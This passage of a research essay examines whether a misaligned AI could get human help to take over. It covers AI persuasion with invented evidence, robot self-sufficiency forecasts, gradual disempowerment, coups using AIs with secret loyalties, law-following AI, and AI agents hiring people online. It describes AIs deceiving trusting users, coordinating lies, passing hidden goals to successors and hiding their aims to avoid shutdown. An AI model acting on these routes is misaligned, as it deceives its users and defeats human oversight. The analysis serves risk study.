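An AI could still get help by asking people who already trust it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) describes a hypothetical busy politician whose AI has long given excellent advice. Over a month, the AI turns the politician against a longtime human adviser, using selected and sometimes invented evidence. The invented evidence looks like the true and surprising things the AI has said before, so the politician has no particular reason to check it.

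The adviser, or a rival AI, might expose the lie. According to the post, this probably would not work in most cases, because the politician's AI also chooses and summarises much of what the politician reads, and a rival AI would need both a motive and an opportunity to expose the lie. Politicians who distrusted their AI might also lose out to those who relied on it. The post deliberately assumes a bad case, in which AIs are better than people at all remote work and may collude with one another. Even then, it says, some precautions could help, such as not letting copies of an AI across a government share one large memory, which would make it harder for them to coordinate their lies.

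## How long AI will depend on human labour and skill

Refusing to help an AI matters only while the AI needs help. A third group of researchers thinks this need is real but temporary, because AI and robots will eventually do everything that AI now needs people to do. Their estimates of when this will happen differ by decades. If the need lasts five years, institutions have little time to learn how to use AI's dependence on people, whereas fifty years might be long enough for laws and professions to adjust.

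### What self-sufficiency would take

AI would stop depending on human labour once it became self-sufficient. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defined self-sufficient AI in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She described it as a set of AI systems, together with the physical infrastructure they rely on, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

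To keep running, the AIs would first need robots to repair and eventually replace power lines and buildings as they wear out. Growth would be harder. For a while the AIs could run more copies of themselves on the same chips by making their software more efficient. After that they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power stations. In the long run they would also need substitutes for scarce materials and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

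Under this definition, an AI that could run every power station would still depend on people if people went on running them. Owners could delay self-sufficiency by keeping some jobs for humans, but Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate as fast as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold the AI industry back by more than a couple of years once the technology works.

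In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggested measuring dependence by how much output a sector would lose without people. In every major sector that loss has always been 100%, because machines such as tractors have needed people to operate them. She calls AI "adequate" in a sector once it can produce anything there unaided. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed the sector up. AI that was adequate at making and powering chips would be close to self-sufficient, although if it made very few chips, it might lose old ones faster than it could replace them.

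The same measure gives a rough idea of how much disruption people could cause by all stopping work at once, which might be a lot even at parity. Their leverage would shrink in several stages, and AI researchers would probably lose theirs first. Cotra thinks AI is already close to adequacy in AI research and could reach supremacy there a few years later. Production would follow as companies built enough robots and other machines for the AI to operate.

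### Ten years or fifty

Asterisk published a debate in 2026 between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's forecast draws on his reporting about earlier machines. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around George Mason University and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has since grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't identify a major hardware breakthrough that the robots still needed. He suspects that profit margins were thin and that keeping the robots working took too much engineering and human labour.

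Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will automate physical work and software work at the same time, and that AI will become much more intelligent in general. Starship's delivery robots may be a poor guide to that future, because delivering lunch earns little. A robot that could help build chip factories would be worth far more, so companies would accept higher repair bills.

### Hands, brains and repairs

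Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful but disagree about why. Cotra leans towards blaming their brains. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. He says robots can dance but struggle to pick something up without crushing it, which takes exactly the right amount of force. Human hands have many touch sensors to help with this.

The interviewer, Clara Collier, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers don't yet have the sensors to record what a human hand feels, so robots lack the data to learn from. Others reply that robots could use different senses, much as self-driving cars add radar and lidar to their cameras.

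Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, takes Cotra's side in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also performed surgery remotely. The machines were physically capable of the work when a person controlled them. People also farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. These examples show that crude hands can do skilled work, but not that they can do it cheaply. Binder says remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present.

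Lee's argument about durability is harder to answer. A human body heals and can work for decades, but nobody will buy a robot if its elbow motor wears out after a week. For most tasks, he expects companies to prefer simpler machines, such as an arm bolted to the factory floor. These would do 95–99% of a job, and a person would bring them parts and fix breakdowns.

Robots may not have to last nearly as long as people, though. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If it lasted a year, it would save more than eight times its price, not counting electricity and repairs. These figures assume the robot does as much work per hour as a person, which today's humanoids mostly don't.

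Lee also concedes that quantity could make up for quality. Cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines, for example with bigger knobs. He told Cotra that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots weren't amazing.

### Robots and robotaxis so far

The number of humanoid robots is rising rapidly. Companies shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

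Nobody has an exact count of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese firms alone. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432% on a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). A Chinese industry committee put China's shipments at more than 40,000, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). Growth has also been faster than Morgan Stanley expected. By mid-2026, the bank had raised its forecast for China's shipments that year from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026).

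Few of these robots do work that would keep an AI running. According to Eastmoney's figures, most of the recent growth came from robots that serve the public in parks, shops and similar places. AgiBot, the largest maker by IDC's count, has more than 300 robots performing and giving tours at a theme park. It also has robots doing quality checks on a tablet production line in Nanchang, which is closer to what Cotra has in mind. AgiBot's view of the difficulties resembles Lee's. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), the company describes building a prototype, designing for mass production and arranging long-term maintenance as separate challenges.

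If companies shipped 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and doubled shipments every year, they would have built about 100 million by the end of 2036. IDC's forecast of more than 750,000 by 2030 implies about that pace, if it refers to annual shipments. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable robots, so he and Cotra may not disagree much about the speed of scaling up. They disagree more about whether that period has begun, since Lee doesn't think today's robots are anything like that prototype.

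Robotaxis are further along. Waymo has about 4,000 driverless cars and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February, and by October there were over half a million. Lee recalls that ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, but nobody could predict how long the remaining 1% would take.

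Waymo still needs staff to steer cars remotely out of traffic jams, vacuum them and plug them in (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Lee expects the same pattern elsewhere, with people doing the last few per cent of a job while the business as a whole grows.

### If a few tasks still need people

Binder thinks a few such tasks wouldn't hold an automated economy back for long. He assumes that companies have AI that can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost. To estimate how fast an economy run by this AI could grow, he uses 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An economy that no longer needs human workers can put most of its output into more factories and robots. With 2017 production methods, its output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included.

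The start would be slower, because the first robots would have to come from today's factories. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two, while robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. More people might even work in factories during this boom.

Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it. Production could then grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and by that time AI would probably have learned the last tasks too. But this assumes that people are willing to do the work. The people doing those tasks could seriously disrupt production by stopping work, unless some of the millions who had lost other jobs replaced them.

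Replacing the workers who do the tasks machines still can't might be slow because, as Lee points out, those tasks would be scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs someone to do the 1% of the work that its robots can't, that person has to be at the mine, so an unemployed accountant in Chicago is of little immediate use.

AI might also replace human labour with something other than robots. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research to invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which is close to Yudkowsky's example. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he notes that engineers can build aeroplanes and still can't build a machine that lands on a branch as efficiently as a bird. He thinks an equivalent of the human body might require a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. We couldn't tell from the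 number of robots in the world how close an AI was to such an invention.

### The unwritten knowledge of chip plants

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know how to deal with particular machines, including which settings prevent which faults, and much of what they know isn't in any textbook. An AI that lost those people would have the same problem.

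In *The Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng argues that even a superintelligent AI would depend on the human-run chip industry for at least 10 to 20 years. As evidence, dnhkng compares two chip makers, TSMC and Samsung. They have comparable research budgets, and both buy their most advanced machines from ASML, the only company that makes them. Yet in 2025 over 90% of TSMC's chips from one advanced process worked, against about 50% of Samsung's. dnhkng attributes the gap to experience that nobody has written down. An AI that seized power by force would lose the cooperation of the people who have that experience.

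Cotra gives two answers. Companies may already have trained AI on this knowledge by then, because automating the work would be profitable. Or AI may have become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The first answer depends on how profitable automation would be. Cotra says AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and Collier says American chip plants struggle to find trained staff. Lee is less sure, because he thinks plants have probably automated most of their routine work and the main obstacle to building more may be expertise that is hard to write down. But if he's right, companies have a strong reason to record that expertise, because they could then open plants where experts are scarce.

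dnhkng's own figures also suggest that people can pass the knowledge on fairly quickly when they want to. TSMC trains American engineers for its Arizona plant by sending them to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months. If TSMC's experts taught AI systems in the same way, they would have given the knowledge away before any takeover, as part of their jobs.

Chips already in data centres would also keep working for some time after production stopped, and the AIs running on them could use that time to experiment. Unwritten knowledge therefore protects people best against an AI that seizes power early and suddenly, before the plants are automated. A more patient AI could wait for the plants' owners to automate them.

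### Workers with earpieces

Cotra also asked Lee about a less demanding milestone than full self-sufficiency, an AI population that a thousand people keep running by doing unskilled physical work. The workers would wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI could see what they saw and direct them. Millions of robots would do most of the work, and people would fill the gaps, as in the most automated factories today.

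Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace people entirely. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, because somebody has to work in the mines, climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables. Later he was less certain of the number, which he thought could be in the millions or even the hundreds of millions. He also doubted that people would put up with it.

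Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people too. On these very rough numbers, Lee's earpiece society would reduce the AI's need for human expertise more than its need for human labour. Cotra wants someone to work out the real figure and track it as it falls, because once it reaches thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough to keep AI going.

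People may put up with such work more easily than Lee expects. In *Teleoperated Humans*, Jeff Kaufman (2026) argues that AI will soon change physical work mainly by telling people what to do, and that this has already begun with satellite navigation. He describes using an AI to get his music app into Apple's App Store. It planned the process, changed the software and gave him step-by-step instructions for what it couldn't do itself, such as registering as a developer and recording a video of himself whistling. Apple accepted the app on the first attempt. Kaufman says that without the AI he would have had to learn a great deal.

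Kaufman expects the same to happen in jobs where people are paid for their knowledge and the physical movements are fairly simple. Apprentice electricians already learn by working with an expert beside them, and an AI could fill that role through camera glasses. Novices might do 90% of a trade's work this way and leave the hardest 10% to some of the former professionals. He thinks the change will come first to work that usually needs no licence, such as repairing heating and air conditioning, then to electrical work, and much later to surgery. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, also treats human labour directed by AI as the first stage of rapid industrial growth, before robots take over.

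This matters for refusal because skilled workers are easier to organise and license than novices. They have often trained together, they are hard to replace, and a professional body can set rules for them. None of this is true of novices who could start tomorrow, and an AI could dismiss any who objected. Licensing laws would slow the shift to novices, but less so if one licensed electrician could sign off the work of twenty of them.

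Novices are also less likely to recognise a suspicious job. An electrician might wonder why a supposed furniture warehouse needs enough power for thousands of servers, but someone following instructions about which cable to connect probably wouldn't. Kaufman gave his AI's instructions only loose attention, and expects people to give them even less as the systems improve.

### Before and after a takeover

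The debate over self-sufficiency is mainly about what an AI would need after a takeover. Cotra writes that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. But she thinks they might take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work. If Lee is right about the next 50 years, people would have some protection against extinction during that time but could still lose control.

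Seizing power might take fewer and different people than maintaining an economy. A plan that relied on a dictator would need soldiers and officials, and the one Yudkowsky describes needs one person in a laboratory. The tens of millions of people in Lee's estimate are miners, loggers and technicians, and a plotter would not have to approach most of them as long as they kept going to work.

People could still refuse to work after an AI takeover, but at much greater risk. An AI that had taken power could have its own police, and might control everyone's wages and food. Like the factory workers in *AI 2027*, people could be needed and still have almost no leverage. Their work would give the AI a reason to keep them alive, but would not restore their say in what happens.

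A long dependence on human labour could still help people before it ends, by giving a misaligned AI a reason to put off an open fight until robots could repair the damage. That would give people time to discover its real goals.

Cotra suggests that an AI trying to take over in the near future would have to become more self-sufficient, and that people could watch for signs of this. But many of those signs would look like ordinary business, because companies would build automated chip plants and robot factories for profit whether or not an AI was trying to take over.

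## When the help is given lawfully and the people who could refuse are replaced

A company that replaces its accountants with AI is usually acting within the law, and so is a ministry that lets AI draft its regulations. Neither decision involves a suspicious request, so nobody has an obvious reason to refuse. Some researchers think enough decisions like these could give AI control over humanity's future. They would also remove many of the accountants and officials who might have refused to help with something worse later.

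### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out this view in detail. Economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. But the paper suggests it may matter more that these institutions can't function without people's work. If AI does the work instead, the institutions lose this reason to serve people. Deliberate steering gets weaker too, because a strike achieves little if nobody needs the strikers.

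In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies therefore sell mostly to people who earned their money by working. If AI did most of the work, the money would go to whoever controlled the AI, and companies would have less reason to make what everyone else needs.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the army. This need has encouraged states to educate people and give them political rights. It also limits what rulers can do, because soldiers may refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. An automated army might do neither, and AI surveillance could help a state stop protests before they grew. Ideologies have also depended on people, so one that ruined its followers would usually die out with them, but AIs could keep spreading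 one that only harmed people.

This can happen without any AI plotting or disobeying. Executives could simply be using AI to cut costs, and ministers to improve services. People might get richer for a time while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

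Repairing one institution can weaken another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, citizens would depend on it for their living, and it would no longer need revenue from them.

The closest real example is the rentier state, a country whose government is funded by a source such as oil revenue instead of by taxing its citizens. Such governments can be less responsive to the public and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Good institutions can survive this kind of revenue, though. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison is also imperfect because every oil state, Norway included, still needs people as soldiers and officials, and there is not yet an example of a government that doesn't.

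In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) agrees with almost all of this but doubts that taxes matter so much. He thinks ordinary people have influence mainly because they could strike, rebel or not be there to do the work. If he is right, automating the army and essential jobs is more dangerous than any change in who pays tax.

### Why it is hard to abstain

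A manager who saw this coming could keep people in charge, but competitors might not. AI works without rest, and a company can copy a good AI worker but not a good employee. Employers also have to follow rules on pay and safety that don't apply to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to fall behind those that don't. They expect the same to happen to countries, which compete in military power as well as wealth.

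AI can come to make most business decisions even if cautious companies stay in business. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One lets AI make its decisions and grows by 10% a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 5%. After 30 years the cautious firm is more than four times its original size but has only a fifth of the pair's combined business, so AI makes most of the decisions even though neither firm has changed its policy.

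People may lose influence while they still have their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If the successful teams are the ones whose human members defer to the AI, important work could stop reflecting human values even though people still nominally do it.

A rule that binds every competitor keeps caution from putting any one of them at a disadvantage. Airlines don't lose business by putting two pilots in the cockpit, because their rivals have to do it too. But Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI will mostly serve as stopgaps. The more a rule cuts into profits, the harder companies will try to get around it, and a country that adopts it alone may end up weaker than countries that don't.

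### Armies and offices that can't refuse

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone seeking power, but automation could also help someone who does. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from much the same point as Gene Sharp, that even dictators depend on people who may refuse to cooperate, as some did in past coups. A leader could avoid the risk of refusal by replacing these people with AIs that obey only the leader.

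The replacement could also be covert, because an AI with a secret loyalty would appear to serve the public while working for one person. A few executives or officials might get sole use of AI that is better than any expert at weapons design, hacking and strategy. A leader attempting a coup wouldn't have to automate a whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could stop other forces from intervening. If the public went on strike afterwards, AI could do the strikers' jobs.

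Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional official, Nathan Reeves, whom the US government puts in charge of a national AI project. Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AIs that answer only to him, then has those AIs build a secret loyalty into every later system, including the ones that run the army's drones and tanks. When he sends robots to surround the White House, the generals can't countermand them. Replacing the researchers was probably within his authority, and they were gone before he did anything they would have reported.

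The generals would be just as helpless if the robots were following a misaligned AI instead of Reeves. Davidson and colleagues write that most of their routes to a coup apply directly to AI takeover. An AI that designs its successors could pass on its own goals instead of loyalty to its boss. But it would also need the systems in the army and the ministries to share its goals or cooperate with it. That is more likely if they are all copies of one model than if the government buys them from several developers.

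A human coup might turn into an AI takeover. In an online discussion of the report, one contributor pointed out that coup leaders would have to trust their AIs. Most people would oppose the plan, so the leaders couldn't easily ask anyone to check the systems. The AIs might then keep the new ruler as a figurehead as long as it suited them.

### AI workers that refuse

If AI replaces the people who could refuse, developers could try to build AI that refuses too. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that the law should require AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, to follow the law. Such an AI would be loyal to the person it works for but wouldn't break the law for them. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its boss more harm than good.

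They argue that punishment after the fact works badly on AI. Conscience or fear of prison may stop a human official, but an AI that merely does what its boss wants has neither. In one of their examples, an AI running a state prison in the US forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could have sued a human warden. But the AI isn't legally a person, the state in the example is immune from suit, and the medical staff were deceived too, so the prisoner gets no damages.

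Lawyers and computer scientists discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in 2025. They disagreed about how well the threat of lawsuits would restrain companies that use AI agents. But few disputed that the threat would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials, according to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose that anyone who wants to use an AI agent in such a role must first show that it follows the law. Programmers wouldn't have to translate statutes into code, because AI can already read laws and reason about them. The agents would have to respect central parts of criminal and constitutional law, though perhaps not every minor rule.

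In some ways such an AI could be better at refusing than people, since it would have no family to threaten and no debts to pay. But copies of one AI are likely to make the same choice. If an order needs 100 officials and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, there is a 99% chance that at least one will refuse and perhaps warn others. If 100 copies of one AI do the work and always decide alike, the chance of any refusal is only 5%. If training raised that chance to 95%, all 100 copies would very likely refuse together, which officials could not be expected to do.

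The safeguard is only as good as the AI's alignment, and people are worried about misaligned AI. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to make AI reliably obey any set of human constraints. An AI may break the law even if its developers and users want it to comply. A misaligned AI that was waiting for a chance to act might also pass the test for a government job. Law-following AI is therefore a better defence against a human ruler with obedient AI than against AI takeover. Even against a human ruler, it works only if the ruler can't retrain the AI or replace it with a henchman.

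The evidence so far gives little reason to rely on law-following AI. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tested whether AI agents would break EU law while carrying out harmless requests, and found that current alignment methods don't make agents as legally reliable as they need to be. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) put 519 questions based on US military law and ethics rules to 21 language models and found systematic failures. Newer models may do better, and knowing the rules of war is different from refusing to help with a coup. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face is more worrying, because a law-following AI should refuse to break into a real company's computers.

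A law-following AI would also go along with anything legal. It would help a company dismiss its last accountant, and it would serve a leader who had lawfully received emergency powers from parliament. It would not protect against gradual disempowerment if every step were lawful.

Governments could instead keep AI agents out of sensitive work altogether. O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule this out, but they think governments may need AI to supervise other AI. They also think a government might feel it had to adopt AI agents if its foreign rivals were doing so.

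### Votes, ownership and rules

One objection is that people would still own the AI, elect governments and make the rules. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen responded to *Gradual Disempowerment* by arguing that people will own every AI and will therefore control it. Mowshowitz replies that many owners will let their AIs act independently, because owners who supervise closely will lose to those who don't.

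Shareholders already own companies they don't run, and they can still dismiss the managers. But they have to be able to recognise bad management and find someone better. If only another AI can judge the AI in charge or take over its job, ownership gives people much less control.

Political influence doesn't always depend on work, either, since politicians compete for pensioners' votes even though most pensioners have stopped working. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to mean less, as politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and interpret existing ones. Even so, voters could elect someone who promised to reverse this. Whether the winner could keep the promise would depend on which people or AI systems ran the army and the civil service. Law-following AI would help here if it worked, because it would accept the election result even if the previous government didn't.

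Regulators could require a person to approve important decisions. Mowshowitz doubts that this would achieve much if the approvers couldn't follow the AI's reasoning and knew they might lose their jobs for slowing things down. Rules may work better if governments adopt them early. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens, since a government that no longer needed its citizens might not act.

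*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, a chip shortage or a public backlash could interrupt it and give people time to notice what they were losing. But a pause in progress wouldn't necessarily stop automation, because companies could keep replacing people with the AI they already had.

### When an organisation can't run without its AI

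Handing work to AI doesn't by itself disempower people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. But an organisation could easily keep the right to decide and lose any practical way to use it.

Imagine a benefits agency that has replaced 950 of its 1,000 staff with AI. Its director has the legal right to switch the AI off at any time. If the director did, the remaining 50 people could handle perhaps a twentieth of the claims. The former staff would have retired or found other work. Few people would have trained to replace them, because Kulveit and colleagues expect workers and employers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over. Meanwhile, families who rely on benefits would run out of money.

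This changes how much evidence the director needs before acting. Suppose that leaving a misaligned AI running would do $1 billion of harm. If switching it off cost $10 million, the director should do so if the chance that it is misaligned seems greater than 1%. If switching it off cost $500 million, that chance would have to exceed 50%. The AI would have gained leverage over the agency without threatening anyone, and a misaligned AI that hid its goals fairly well might never arouse that much suspicion. The committee in *AI 2027* faces a similar choice when it votes to keep using a suspect system, though its reason is fear of losing a race with China.

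The agency could switch to another developer's AI instead of going back to people. This would be much cheaper, and it is a good reason for governments not to rely on one supplier. But it wouldn't help if the new AI was misaligned too, and the agency still couldn't run without AI. The problem gets worse as more organisations depend on the same system. A bank that switches off its AI can send its customers to another bank, unless all the banks use the same AI and have to switch it off together.

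Organisations could keep a human alternative to AI. The benefits agency might retain enough trained people to handle urgent claims and practise working without AI one day a year. The director would learn from the exercise how dependent the agency had become, before there was any reason for suspicion. But spare staff cost money every year and are rarely needed, so companies under competitive pressure would probably cut them unless the law required their rivals to keep them too.

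Going back could become impractical long before AI can do without human labour. The researcher known as Davidad, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guessed in early 2025 that people might irrecoverably lose control within one to five years, but he thought extinction was still 10 to 20 years away, partly because robotics is difficult. If he is right about the order of events, people would have to refuse while the AI still looked like a useful product and they had no evidence against it.

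## Paying and deceiving: what happens when a remote employer hires strangers

Whether an AI could get help by payment or deception depends on how strangers respond to an employer they never meet. Until recently, the only evidence came from human employers, some of them criminals or foreign governments. In 2026, AI agents began hiring people too, on websites built for the purpose and, in one case, to staff a shop. As far as anyone knows, none of these AIs was attempting a takeover, but they had the same problem that an AI attempting one would have, which is getting physical work done without a body.

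### Errands for anyone who asks

RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can pay people for errands, reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch in February 2026. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 job postings publicly visible on the site on 20 February. Of these, 99 had come through channels meant for software. People can also use those channels, and an AI can operate an ordinary web page, so 99 is not a count of AI employers, but many of those postings look automated. The busiest account, which called itself "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor" at different times, posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart.

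The jobs were strange and varied. An account named Clawdia asked for someone to hand a man in Barcelona a cold drink at exactly 19:30. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining, "I need a body." An automated system asked workers to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer back to a computer. A coding assistant appeared to be hiring people for parts of its programming work, possibly without its owner's knowledge.

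The median price was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the jobs paid under $10. The jobs still drew many applications. Mehta and Deshkumar report 50,953, although their breakdown by channel adds up to only 29,953. Even the lower total averages about 100 per posting. A few very popular jobs account for much of that total, but the median posting still had 29 applications.

Many people also applied for jobs that should have worried them. A posting for new email accounts in bulk drew 87 applications, and one for help with the one-time codes that protect online accounts drew 79. The argument that an AI would get help by asking enough people allowed for the possibility that only one person in 10,000 might agree. On RentAHuman, an AI with a small, odd job would have had to ask far fewer people than that.

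Although people applied for these jobs, nearly all of the 12,049 places for workers in the 303 postings were still empty. One of the researchers applied for a trivial job, followed an Instagram page as instructed and sent a screenshot as proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid. So the study is better evidence that people are willing to work for unknown clients than that the clients get much done.

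The workers also could not reliably find out who the client was. The site labelled 300 of the 303 postings "human", including all 99 that came through the software channels. Anyone who took a job from an AI there would probably have been an unwitting helper, even if the job was innocent.

RentAHuman seemed to have no moderation at the time, so Mehta and Deshkumar tested what a little moderation would have achieved. They wrote seven simple screening rules that looked for things like requests to create accounts, and ran them on the postings. The rules flagged 52 postings, and the researchers counted only one of these as a mistake. This result probably makes the rules look better than they are, because the researchers wrote them after reading the same postings. Their own list of abusive jobs also has only 35 entries, so if that number is right, at least 17 of the 52 flags were wrong. Even so,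 one moderator could check 52 postings in an afternoon.

Rules like these catch crude fraud, but they would probably let through a request to collect a parcel.

Some of the early enthusiasm may have been curiosity about a new website. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Clients had already cancelled 404 of them, and two rival sites were almost empty.

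Of the 779 listings, 676 (87%) were labelled "human". Only 72, from 20 display names, named an agent or bot as the client. The labels come from the users or the platform, and nobody outside the company can verify them. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told El País that most listings come from "humans who run or use agents", which could describe anything from a person typing with an AI's help to an agent that its owner rarely checks. The 87% is therefore weak evidence about how many employers on the site are AIs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, cautions against generalising from such measurements until researchers have repeated them on other platforms and at other times.

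Two examples in the El País article, Pérez Colomé's *Hire a human* (2026), may be more informative than the totals. In Budapest, somebody earned $70 by standing in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." The client was actually an artist who wanted to try the website. In Porto, somebody accepted €9 to walk slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and film it. The listing gave no reason. People will evidently do harmless things for a stranger without knowing why, but these examples don't show what they would do if the job looked risky.

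A remote client also has to check whether the worker did the job. YeckehZaare found that 37% of the listings asked for a photo and 31% for proof of the worker's identity. A client can therefore learn a great deal about a worker who knows almost nothing about the client. This helps an AI supervise people it can't see, but the photos, messages and payments are also records investigators could later use.

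### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave in real situations, opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and put an AI agent named Luna in charge. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and then looked for staff, because the shop needed somebody to open it every day.

Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, invited 20 candidates to phone interviews and offered jobs to a handful, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026). It made some of the offers after about three minutes. It turned down people with computer science degrees because they had never worked in a shop. The founders say they watched the hiring without intervening.

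Andon Labs says Luna disclosed that it was an AI "when directly asked, but didn't always lead with it." Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* quotes one exchange in which a candidate remarked that the interviewer's camera was off, and Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Some candidates began an interview without realising the interviewer was an AI. Luna told the truth when the subject came up, so the experiment didn't test how long a lie would have lasted. Luna still filled two full-time jobs, so the truth didn't put everyone off.

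People supplied nearly everything that made those jobs possible. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at about $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. Its staff also helped with permits. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the company is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. Luna couldn't have kept the shop going on its earnings. As of April, it had spent around $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth, and by August it still hadn't made a profit.

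Luna's authority over the staff was limited too. In August it became known for firing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it, so Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time. By December the shop's screen listed a much newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, according to KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, so the forgetfulness may not last.

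Physical labour is one of the inputs a takeover would need, and Luna got it easily once it had money and legal standing. A misaligned AI without a company behind it would first have to find somebody to sign the lease, pass the bank's identity checks to open an account, and put their name on the employment contracts. This person is the human ally in Karnofsky's scenario. The ally might have to know a good deal, but the staff hired afterwards would not.

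### Human employers with something to hide

Governments and criminals have been hiring strangers remotely for much longer than AI has. Three sets of cases are especially relevant because the employer was far away and hid who it was or what it wanted.

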